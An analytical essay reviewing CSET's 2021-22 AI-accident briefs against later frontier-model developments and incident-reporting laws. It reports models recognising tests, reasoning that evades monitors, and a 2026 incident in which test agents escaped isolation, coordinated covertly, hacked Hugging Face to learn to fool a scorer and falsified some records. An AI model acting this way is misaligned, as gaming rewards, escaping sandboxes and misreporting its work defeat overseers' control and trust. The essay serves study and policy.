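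Calibration could make the job manageable. If the system sent only its least certain 1% of decisions for review, 21 people could check all 10,000 of them. But the system may also be confident in some wrong decisions, and the reviewers would not see those.

Speed, one of Arnold and Toner's five risk factors, can leave people no time to respond. They also describe badly designed controls, which people have blamed for aircraft crashes and for collisions between US Navy ships and other vessels. In another of their stories, a tanker's captain relies on a vision system so good that crews have begun to skip the human lookout, who was supposed to catch its failures. The tanker hits floating debris one foggy night and spills toxic chemicals.

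A rule that requires a human in the loop therefore provides little safety unless that person has enough time, information and authority to overrule the machine. Officials could test whether operators can do this by planting faults in realistic drills and counting how many they catch. Pinelis said at the 2020 launch that designers of automated tools should consider how the people using them might behave. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testers, now lists "calibrated trust" and human-machine teaming among the things to test.

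### Models that recognise a test

The 2021 briefs assumed that a system would behave the same way in a test as in use if the situations were alike. That assumption has become harder to defend. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, published a joint study of scheming, which is when a model secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. They tested a training method meant to reduce it. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the method cut covert behaviour in models such as o3 and o4-mini from around 13% to 0.4%.

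However, the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself made them behave better. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) warns that the models' growing ability to recognise tests complicates the results. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use. The tests were also deliberately unusual, and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) calls them controlled, so the original 13% is not a rate for ordinary use either.

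This undermines the earlier calculation. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests but detects that 9,000 of them are tests, and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 1,000 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test. The upper bound on its failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 failures a day at a million decisions a day. The developer may not know which tests the model detected, and so may not know which bound applies.

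Researchers often learn that a model has recognised a test by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering or acting. This text is far easier to read than millions of parameters, and Rudner and Toner did not anticipate it in their brief. But it may not match what the model computes, a weakness that Rudin saw in all separate explanations.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, though the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to try. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

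OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often. This is encouraging, but if the monitors rely on the model's written reasoning, part of the drop could be misbehaviour they missed. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought.

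Some outside experts fear that other companies will copy Astra's reported use of looped Transformers and extend it until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. This design passes information through the same layers of a network repeatedly. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo urges OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping that reasoning open to monitoring. He points out that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. Arnold and Toner's warning about competitive pressure applies here too, since a company that keeps its models readable could fall behind one that doesn't.

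## Frontier-model risk: what the reports covered and left out

Most of the accidents in CSET's explainers happen because a machine works badly. The explainers contain little about frontier-model risk, which can come from a model's capability. A highly capable general-purpose model might give a criminal expert help with a cyberattack, or pursue an aim its developer never intended and prevent people from stopping it. Other CSET reports from 2021 and 2022 dealt with some of these dangers.

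### Fragile machines and capable machines

Arnold and Toner call modern AI powerful in many ways but "profoundly fragile in others", and they mainly want to make it more reliable. Reliability doesn't help when the danger comes from what a system can do. Suppose a program finds 5 of every 100 security flaws in software, and its developer improves it until it finds 50. The improvement helps a company secure its own software, but it also helps a criminal find ten times as many ways into other people's. In the criminal's case, the program has made no error that an engineer could correct.

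The two kinds of danger are different, but they overlap. In Arnold and Toner's blackout story, the power-station program OptiVolt2 wrecks the turbines because it is very good at exploiting price changes, and a less capable program might have done less damage.

Officials would also have to intervene with the developer of a model, not just the organizations that use it. A hospital can test ambulance-routing software on its own data because the software has one job. A hospital, a bank and a school that use the same language model have little reason to check whether it could help someone design a virus, and probably couldn't if they tried. The developer is better able to check, and may have to act before release because someone could steal the model or it could do harm during training. Arnold and Toner came close to this argument when they warned that one flaw could affect every copy of a system,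 but their example was a fleet of cars that all do the same job.

The developer of a general-purpose model therefore carries more of the responsibility. The difference is mostly one of emphasis, because a hospital that let a chatbot set drug doses unchecked would still be at fault, and Arnold and Toner's stories also include careless developers, such as the maker of the skin-cancer app.

In one of Arnold and Toner's stories, an American defence system mistakes a glare over the Bering Strait for missiles and fires interceptors, and Chinese commanders order a retaliatory strike. Few frontier-model scenarios are worse than a war between nuclear powers, so the two kinds of risk differ less in scale than they seem to. *What Is AI Safety?* argues against drawing a sharp line between catastrophic harms and social harms such as bias, and calls for researchers on both to take part in political discussions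 of safety. That is a good reason to consult both groups, but the remedies may still differ. In most of the stories, people could switch the machine off once they understood the problem, whereas people who lost control of a frontier model might be unable to stop it even then.

### An autopilot that overrides its pilots

Arnold and Toner do mention loss of control. They write that an AI system might "actively resist being controlled", because its designers built it to or because it learned to in training. They follow this with a story about Flight 77. As the plane descends into Dallas, faulty wiring causes the autopilot to bank hard. The pilots pull back on the control wheel, but a "smart stabilization" feature softens sudden movements to keep the plane steady. The plane crashes into a hotel and kills hundreds of people.

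The story illustrates only resistance that engineers designed into a system. The autopilot gains nothing by keeping the pilots out, and engineers could remove the feature or add a switch that disables it. A system that had learned to resist might disable the switch, as a program could in DeepMind's 2017 off-switch test, but Arnold and Toner give no example of this. An official who knew only the autopilot story would probably think the problem was badly designed controls.

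General-purpose models are almost absent too. GPT-3 appears only in an endnote, and Arnold and Toner cite an article about Amazon's voice assistant Alexa for their description of simple question-and-answer interfaces. Each of their twelve stories is about software built for a specific task, such as finding vehicles in drone footage or routing drivers around traffic. Optimizr, the chip-factory program, comes closest to a modern AI agent because it chooses and sends its own commands, but it controls only one factory.

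Arnold and Toner also thought the machine learning models of 2020 could easily still be in use decades later, like COBOL, a programming language from 1960 that banks and government agencies still use. This was a sensible warning about hospitals and power stations, where replacing software is slow and expensive. But it directed attention to flaws that would persist in old models, while the frontier danger came from new models with abilities the old ones lacked.

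### CSET's experiments with GPT-3

Other researchers at CSET had already studied the dangers of a general-purpose model. *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021, two months before *AI Accidents*, examined whether GPT-3 could write disinformation. OpenAI gave the researchers free access to the model, which was not open to the public. They tried it on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns.

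| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Write many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excelled with little human help |
| Turn a headline into a story that fits a given worldview | Did well, and more consistently after extra training |
| Rewrite a news article from a new point of view | Did reasonably well, in a small study |
| Invent material for a conspiracy theory such as QAnon | Copied the style easily; the effect on followers is unclear |
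| Target a racial or religious group to prompt action or deepen divisions | With a human editor, wrote credible messages in minutes, using stereotypes and racist language |
| Change people's views on an international issue | With a human choosing the messages, changed some survey answers |

For the last task, the researchers showed people five short messages, written by GPT-3 and selected by a person, about American sanctions on China. The share who opposed sanctions doubled. That could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%, so the doubling alone doesn't show how many people changed their minds. People also answered just after reading the messages, so the effect may not last. CSET rightly presented the result as evidence about what a person and GPT-3 could do together.

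Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes researchers, including Ben Buchanan, as saying that no existing system could replace the whole of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran a campaign to influence the 2016 American election. Buchanan thought AI's main advantage was scale, because operators could quickly try many versions of a message. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) later supported the concern about persuasion, finding that propaganda written by GPT-3 persuaded people nearly as much as real propaganda from Iran or Russia.

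CSET understood that a model could be dangerous because it worked well. Its researchers nevertheless recommended acting mainly against fake social media accounts and other means of spreading messages, rather than the model. This made sense because GPT-3's text was hard to distinguish from human writing, and they thought Russia or China could build a similar model, so restrictions on OpenAI would not have been enough.

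CSET also worked with OpenAI on the subject before ChatGPT made it famous. In October 2021, researchers from CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory held a workshop on language models and influence operations, in which Lohn took part. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a joint paper by Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues published in January 2023, drew on the workshop.

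### How fast models could grow

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, asked how long developers could keep making models more capable by using more computing power, or "compute". In 2018 researchers at OpenAI had found that the compute for the largest models had been doubling about every 3.4 months since 2012, and Lohn and Musser worked out what it would cost to keep this up. Continuing that trend to the end of 2021 would have meant a model that cost over $450 million to train. The cost *m* months later would be

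$450 million × 2^(*m*/3.4).

After ten months this cost would reach about $3.5 billion, as much as the National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory. After 34 months it would reach about $460 billion, roughly the same share of today's American economy as the Apollo programme took each year in its own time. By mid-2026 one model would cost more than the United States produces in a year. Even if chips became cheap enough that a dollar bought twice as much compute every four years, that point would come only five months later.

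Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might already be slowing. Their conclusion was sound, but growth in compute can slow a great deal and still be very fast. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* cites their argument and gives a doubling time of six months for the deep learning era. At that rate, compute grows about a thousandfold in five years, compared with roughly 200,000-fold at the older rate. In March 2024, CNAS thought private companies could eventually fund models that used the equivalent of about a million times the compute that trained GPT-4, counting improvements in algorithms as well as hardware.

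Lohn and Musser expected compute to keep growing and did not predict an end to progress. However, they wrote in their summary of an "impending slowdown", which could have led a busy official to expect only modest improvements. They also suggested that GPT-4 had been slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products such as Codex, which writes computer code. OpenAI released GPT-4 fourteen months later.

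Lohn and Musser noticed one of the main reasons to worry about frontier models: with enough compute, a model can acquire skills far beyond those its developers trained it for. GPT-3 had learned to write passable code and simple music, although nobody had explicitly intended it to. A developer therefore can't list a new model's abilities in advance and has to test for them. They used the point mainly to argue that vetted outside researchers should have access to large models. They acknowledged that wider access could help people misuse a model, and doubted that any firm rule could settle when to allow it.

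CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI?* later warned that compute "isn't the all-purpose lever" many policymakers wanted. Talent probably limits most AI researchers more than compute does, and many uses of AI have to run on modest hardware. This is a strong objection to using compute to steer the whole field, but a weaker one to supervising the few developers who train the largest models, because those developers need so much hardware. Lohn and Musser themselves calculated that a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 would take 7,600 specialised chips running for a year.

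### Wider views from the same year

The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (August 2021), which Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford published a month after *AI Accidents*. A foundation model learns from broad data, and developers then adapt it to many tasks. Bommasani and colleagues warned that everything built on such a model could inherit its defects. In Arnold and Toner's fleet of cars, one flaw causes the same kind of crash many times, whereas a flaw in a foundation model could appear in a legal assistant, a medical adviser and a customer-service program, whose owners might not realise that their problems had a common source. The Stanford researchers also stressed that nobody fully understood what these models could do.

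*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (September 2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, is even closer to the later debate. Hendrycks's 2023 summary opens with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. Much of the research agenda also appears in CSET's briefs, including protection against attacks, better calibration and goals that are hard to specify.

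Hendrycks and his co-authors added three subjects that Arnold and Toner had hardly touched. They wanted researchers to screen models for hazardous capabilities, because abilities can emerge unexpectedly, and to find ways to detect unintended goals such as self-preservation or power-seeking, which could help a system achieve almost any other aim. They also worried that attackers might steal models too dangerous to spread. These subjects cover most of what people now mean by frontier-model risk, so the ideas were available in 2021, but they appeared in a paper for machine learning researchers that few officials would have come across.

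Both works came out too late for Arnold and Toner to use. Rudner and Toner could have drawn on them for their December 2021 brief on specification, but discussed only single-task systems.

### Why Arnold and Toner kept to accidents

A lack of evidence can explain only part of the omission. CSET had run its own experiments on disinformation by May 2021, and OpenAI had shown it what GPT-3 could do. Evidence about loss of control was much thinner and came mostly from small simulations, such as DeepMind's grids and the robot that fooled its human monitor. Arnold and Toner had promised scenarios with technology that existed or soon would, so a story about a model escaping its developer would have been hard to include.

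They also limited their subject to accidents, which they describe as another urgent concern alongside deliberate misuse, a real risk that they say deserves attention. That explains why they left disinformation to their colleagues, but not why half of the autopilot passage is missing, since a system that learns to resist control could do harm nobody intended.

Arnold and Toner may have based most of their stories on real incidents partly for the sake of credibility. They cite Amodei and colleagues, who had warned that extreme scenarios invite speculation, and real incidents would have helped to persuade sceptical officials. But they don't give this as a reason, and they may simply have thought ordinary accidents were more urgent.

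The funder's influence is a weaker explanation for what the reports left out. Open Philanthropy feared premature regulation, yet Arnold and Toner raise the possibility of requiring companies to disclose some accidents. The foundation had also supported CSET partly because of the risks of advanced AI, so it had little reason to discourage writing about them.

In their brief, Arnold and Toner expected AI to spread through society as electricity had, and the dangers to grow as people put fragile systems into more places. They compared AI's arrival to a new industrial revolution, but they attributed most of the danger to where people would use AI and gave little attention to what a much more capable model could do by itself. Their forecast and their choice of subject are enough to explain this omission without a hidden motive.

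### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the test, ExploitGym, as a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find a way into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate and off the internet. The agents got around both restrictions, used a shared internal service as a message board, and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

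Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack, out of tens of thousands in the tests. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research at OpenAI's invitation. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied largely on AI tools, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI chose the period they could study and could remove confidential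 details. The counts and the descriptions of the agents' motives are therefore estimates, though they are based on much better access than outsiders usually get.

The trouble seems to have started with impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task outside this group. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any task without solving it. METR reports that the agents expected the automatic scorer to check how they got their answers, and that most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

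Nobody at OpenAI intended the attack and nobody misused the models, so it was an AI accident in Arnold and Toner's broad sense. Each of their three categories explains part of it.

The scorer had a specification problem, since it rewarded the right answer however an agent got it. Rudner and Toner advised asking what perverse behaviour an objective could encourage, and someone who asked this about ExploitGym could easily have predicted cheating. But a stricter scorer might not have prevented the attack, because the agents attacked Hugging Face to beat a stricter scorer that they imagined they faced. Some of them also wrote that the attack was outside their task and then joined it, so they had not simply misunderstood their instructions. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising an impossible task and stopping.

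Robustness helps to explain how the behaviour spread. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in some settings, and it believes this led them to cooperate in tests where they were supposed to work alone. The agents also followed one another's instructions too readily. One agent paused because its next step was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to. This resembles a prompt injection, with an AI agent in place of a human attacker. The category fits the attack itself less well, because the agents found and combined previously unknown security flaws rather than malfunctioning as an image classifier does when it mislabels a picture.

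Assurance explains the most about the break-in. OpenAI had programs that monitor models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, which is probably generous because it improved them after studying the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. One team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related problem in July did not know how significant that was.

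Arnold and Toner wrote about operators who stop watching a machine, but not about a machine that alters the record its operators would check. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all from small trials. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but a false record could mislead a person just as well.

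None of the three categories accounts for how capable the agents were. A weaker model with the same scorer and no monitors would probably have failed its tasks and harmed nobody. Arnold and Toner warned that identical copies share the same faults, but these copies also gained abilities by dividing up the work, sharing discoveries and taking risks for the group. They did not all behave alike, and some refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical.

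The known damage was limited. The agents took some private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says its customers' data were unaffected. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it shows that loss of control is now possible. The four causes it found in the models were cheating for reward, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and agents adopting one another's goals. These do not include a wish to avoid shutdown, so the incident is evidence for only some of the fears about loss of control.

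The attack on Hugging Face also happened before deployment, the stage at which Arnold and Toner expected most harm. They worried about companies deploying systems without enough testing, but in this case the test caused the harm. OpenAI ran ExploitGym partly to decide what safeguards its models would need on release, and it gave them fewer safeguards for the test than its public products have. In a later experiment, ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls made a model over 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during the test. A rule that covered only released products would not have applied to the agents that carried out the attack.

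## What the reports asked for, and what governments did

In July 2021, Arnold and Toner's brief *AI Accidents* recommended that the US federal government help companies share information about accidents, pay for safety research, develop standards and tests, and cooperate with other countries. Governments have since acted in all four areas, but many other people wanted the same things, and some of the work had begun before the brief appeared. A later law or programme is therefore evidence of the brief's influence only if a document or a participant connects the two.

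### A database of accidents

Engineers can learn from an accident only if they hear about it. Arnold and Toner pointed to two American examples, the National Transportation Safety Board's database of aviation accidents and the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which companies and officials exchange warnings about cyberattacks. They suggested that the government consider similarly collecting reports of AI accidents and near misses. Companies have an obvious reason to keep failures quiet, so Arnold and Toner wrote that the government could encourage or require reporting. It could protect commercial secrets, agree on a standard format, or "even mandate disclosure of certain types of incidents".

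A private collection, the AI Incident Database, had existed since 2018. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies, opened it to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit a press report of harm involving AI, and editors group the reports by incident. On 8 July 2021, McGregor (2021) announced in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that CSET had designed a classification for the database and that Georgetown students had applied it to every incident. This let users find, for example, incidents that harmed people of one race more than others.

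The brief's best-documented outside connection is to McGregor and the database. McGregor wrote that the classification "serves as the basis for their primer on AI accidents" and named Arnold and Toner among the people who built it. Arnold and Toner thanked McGregor and cited the database repeatedly. "Basis" is probably too strong, since their three kinds of failure came from DeepMind. The connection also doesn't show that the government listened to either group, because both were private and already working together.

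McGregor warned that the collection was lopsided. Most people who submitted incidents lived in English-speaking countries, and staff at the Partnership's member organisations had supplied much of the early data, which helps explain why Google, Facebook and Amazon appeared so often. By September 2023 the database held 547 incidents, according to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a CSET brief by Dixon and Frase (2024). A rival collection, the AIAAIC Repository, had more than 1,100 entries, but it included controversies as well as incidents and classified harm differently, so researchers could not easily combine the two.

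Both collections depend on journalists. A car crash makes the news, but a hospital program that gives some patients worse care may not, because nobody may notice. A rising count could therefore mean more accidents, more use of AI or more reporters on the subject, which is a problem for anyone who uses the count to show that AI is getting more dangerous. Mitchell (2025), in *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks*, quotes a later CSET report that says harmful incidents have "surged" and suggests that current prevention may be falling short. Recorded incidents did surge, but the data can't show how much of the increase reflects a rise in actual incidents.

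Dixon and Frase looked at how other industries handle the problem. American healthcare relied on voluntary reports, which missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. Transport did better because boards investigated the root causes of accidents. Dixon and Frase therefore recommended combining compulsory and voluntary reports from companies with reports from the public, and having an independent agency investigate the worst cases. In January 2025 CSET followed this with a list of what a compulsory report should contain, including the severity of the harm, technical data about the system and the circumstances of the incident. Arnold and Toner had treated compulsory reporting as one option among several, but it was now central to CSET's advice.

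Dixon and Frase found that, as of March 2024, there had been no significant attempt in the United States to legislate for AI incident reporting, although China, the European Union, Brazil and Canada had all enacted or proposed rules. Congress did pass a similar law for cyberattacks in March 2022, which required operators of critical infrastructure to report them. Arnold and Toner had mentioned in an endnote that Congress was considering compulsory reports.

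### What the new laws count as an incident

The European Commission's draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, required companies to report serious incidents. Arnold and Toner's brief came out three months later, so it can't have been the source of that requirement. California followed in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a law on the largest models, and New York followed with the RAISE Act that December. The laws differ considerably in what they count as an incident.

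| Law | Who must report | What counts as an incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, under the same definition | "Without undue delay" |
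| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Injury or death from a stolen or altered model, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | In the final version, much the same as in California | 72 hours |

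Article 73 of the EU AI Act is closest to what Arnold and Toner had in mind, because it covers software used for specific tasks, such as sorting job applicants or running part of a power grid. The deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the provider learns of it, and the provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The provider must also investigate the incident and propose a remedy. Before telling the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

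Arnold and Toner's stories show where the definition is uncertain. In their first blackout, a few seconds of bad data shut down several plants. The company could presumably start them again, so it is unclear whether the disruption was "irreversible". In the second, dozens of turbines fail, which looks serious and hard to reverse. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, says many terms in the Act's definition are undefined or vague, and that companies have complained about this. If the skin-cancer app is legally a medical device, Article 73 requires its maker to report only breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. The deaths fall under the separate law on medical devices.

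The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices is a more likely model for Article 73 of the AI Act than anything from Washington, since it uses the same limits of 15, 10 and 2 days. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) names another influence, the common reporting framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The Commission wants reports under the Act to match that framework where possible. Arnold and Toner had suggested the OECD as a forum for work on AI safety, but it had already adopted AI principles in 2019, so its interest in AI didn't depend on their suggestion.

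The European Commission expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 in some cases and August 2028 in others, which appears to delay these reports too. The Article 55 duty for developers of the most capable general-purpose models is already in force. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission's form for these reports states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is a small version of the protection that Arnold and Toner thought companies would need.

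### The first reports to Brussels

The incidents of 2026 tested the European duty almost at once. According to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*, Commission officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about break-ins by the companies' models before telling the public. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules, and by 1 September it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers.

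OpenAI also filed a report about a stranger case. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, to store results and leave links and clues for later agents. Four outside investigators attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Some of the agents also probed the site for security flaws.

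The Commission confirmed in September that it had the report but would not say when it arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls the timing "the whole question", because the law requires a report without undue delay and the agents had been at work since the spring. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI complied. Arnold and Toner wanted a shared body of knowledge about failures, as in aviation, where investigators publish their findings. A confidential report helps the regulator, but other companies can't use it to prevent the same failure.

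OpenAI didn't file a formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the EU's AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. The definition was written for systems that kill people or cut off the electricity, and it is a poor fit for agents that write on an abandoned website. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a 2026 Lawfare article by Herbosch and Hannes Bastians, argues that OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face but that future incidents may not have to be reported.

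The American state laws focus instead on the largest models and the most severe harms. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The cancer app in Arnold and Toner's story causes hundreds of deaths, but its developer would have nothing to report under SB 53 because the app is not a frontier model. None of the software in their other eleven stories is a frontier model either.

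Even the Hugging Face attack fits California's list poorly. Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below a billion dollars. The clause on deception might apply, since some agents falsified records, but it excludes tests designed to elicit deception and requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion covers OpenAI's test, which was designed to measure hacking, and whether the risk was great enough. Still, this clause comes closer than any other in these laws to Arnold and Toner's idea of a near miss, because it can apply before anyone is harmed.

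New York's legislature first passed a broader definition than California's. It covered models that acted without a user's request, stolen models and failed safety controls, but only if the event showed an increased risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul obtained amendments that brought the text close to California's, though New York kept its shorter deadline. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

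A documented source for SB 53 is a June 2025 report on frontier AI that Newsom had commissioned from academic experts. The report recommended a system for reporting harmful events. CSET's years of work on incidents may well have helped make the idea familiar, but the California law is about a kind of model that the 2021 brief hardly mentions.

### Paying for safety research

Arnold and Toner wrote that the government and private companies spent billions on AI research each year and that "almost none of this funding" went to safety. Their source was a 2019 article by their colleague Ben Buchanan about AI and cybersecurity, which is weak support for a claim about the whole field. Seven months later CSET published a better estimate, though it counted papers instead of dollars.

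In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (February 2022), Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya of CSET used a map of the world's scientific literature that groups papers by which others they cite. They looked for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. The search had four steps:

1. They drew up keywords for each subject, such as "adversarial example" and "inverse reinforcement learning".
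2. They found 42 groups in which at least 5% of the papers used a keyword and at least half were about AI.
3. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each group and kept the 13 groups that seemed to be about safety.
4. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13, and dropped any group in which fewer than 40% of the papers were relevant.

Eight groups were left, with 15,197 papers between them. Nearly 2,000 groups in the map were mainly about AI, and they held more than 1.9 million papers, so the eight held about 0.8% of those papers. Not every paper in the eight was about safety. Multiplying each group's size by Toner and Acharya's estimate of the share that was relevant gives about 12,700 papers.

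| Subject | Groups | Papers | Relevant papers, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 5,600 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 4,200 |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 2,900 |
| Total | 8 | 15,197 | 12,700 |

That is 0.67% of the AI papers, but the figures are rough. Each estimate of relevance could be off by ten percentage points, and CSET's appendix gives lower estimates for two of the reward-learning groups, which would reduce the total to about 12,400. The total could also be too low. Toner and Acharya left out the keyword "distributional shift" because researchers throughout machine learning use it, and they expected to have missed relevant papers scattered among other groups. Even if they missed as many papers as they found, the share would be about 1.3%, which still supports their conclusion that safety was a tiny part of the field.

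One group of 4,406 papers, 72% of the robustness total, was almost entirely about adversarial examples. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the prestige of that topic had drawn people away from related problems. Simply giving the field more money might therefore have produced more papers on adversarial examples and little work on ordinary failures like the cancer app's. Toner and Acharya also found that reward learning fitted awkwardly under safety, since much of it aimed to make robots more responsive to their users. Research done for other reasons can still help with a safety problem, but it may leave the hardest part unsolved.

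In 2024 CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2% of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety, and found that the yearly number of safety papers had roughly quadrupled over that time. Comparing this with the earlier share doesn't show that safety's part of the field more than doubled after the brief, because the later count used a computer program to identify safety papers and defined safety more broadly. Nearly all the papers it included would also have been under way or finished before any new government money could reach a laboratory.

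Before Arnold and Toner wrote, Congress had called on the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy, in the defence act for 2021, to invest in "trustworthy AI". Arnold and Toner praised this but questioned how much money would follow. The closest match to their request came in early 2023, when the NSF opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. It offered up to $20 million for research on machine learning systems that could be shown with high confidence to be safe, and made its first awards, worth $10.9 million, that autumn. If government and industry together spent only $2 billion a year on AI research, $20 million would be 1% of one year's spending.

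Part of the money for the NSF programme came from Open Philanthropy, which also paid for most of CSET's work, so it is harder to credit the brief with the programme. The foundation had supported technical research on AI safety for years, including through a fellowship for doctoral students, and Toner and Acharya used the fellowship's list of research topics when they chose their categories. The foundation had thus helped to define the field that CSET measured, and it then helped the government to enlarge that field. The programme probably owes more to the foundation's interest in AI safety than to CSET's recommendations.

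### A framework and a testbed

Arnold and Toner complained that there was no accepted definition of safe AI and no standard way to test a system for accident risk. They wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to supply both. NIST was already working on part of this, because the defence act, which became law on 1 January 2021, had given it two years to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Their brief appeared six months later and mentions this order, so the brief can't have caused it.

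NIST published the framework on 26 January 2023. It divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. For the maker of the skin-cancer app, governing would mean deciding who is responsible for the app's mistakes and who can stop a release. Mapping would mean writing down who will use the app and what happens if it is wrong. Measuring would include testing the app separately on light and dark skin. Managing would mean acting on the results, for example by delaying the release until the maker had more photographs of dark skin.

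A company that did all this conscientiously would very likely have found the fault. But the framework is voluntary, and NIST deliberately left each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. A developer could follow every step, measure 60% accuracy on dark skin, and still release the app with a warning in small print. The framework also lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, including safety, security, fairness and explainability. Several overlap with CSET's categories, but they were common terms by then.

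Arnold and Toner wanted the government to build only one thing, a National AI Testbed. Congress would fund it and NIST would run it as an online platform with standard data, code and simulated environments where anyone could stress-test a system. The idea was older than their brief, which cites a comment that CSET sent to NIST in May 2019. A shared platform would help small developers most, because they can't afford to build their own tests. But once everyone knows the standard test, developers can tune their systems to pass it, which is the problem of a poor proxy again.

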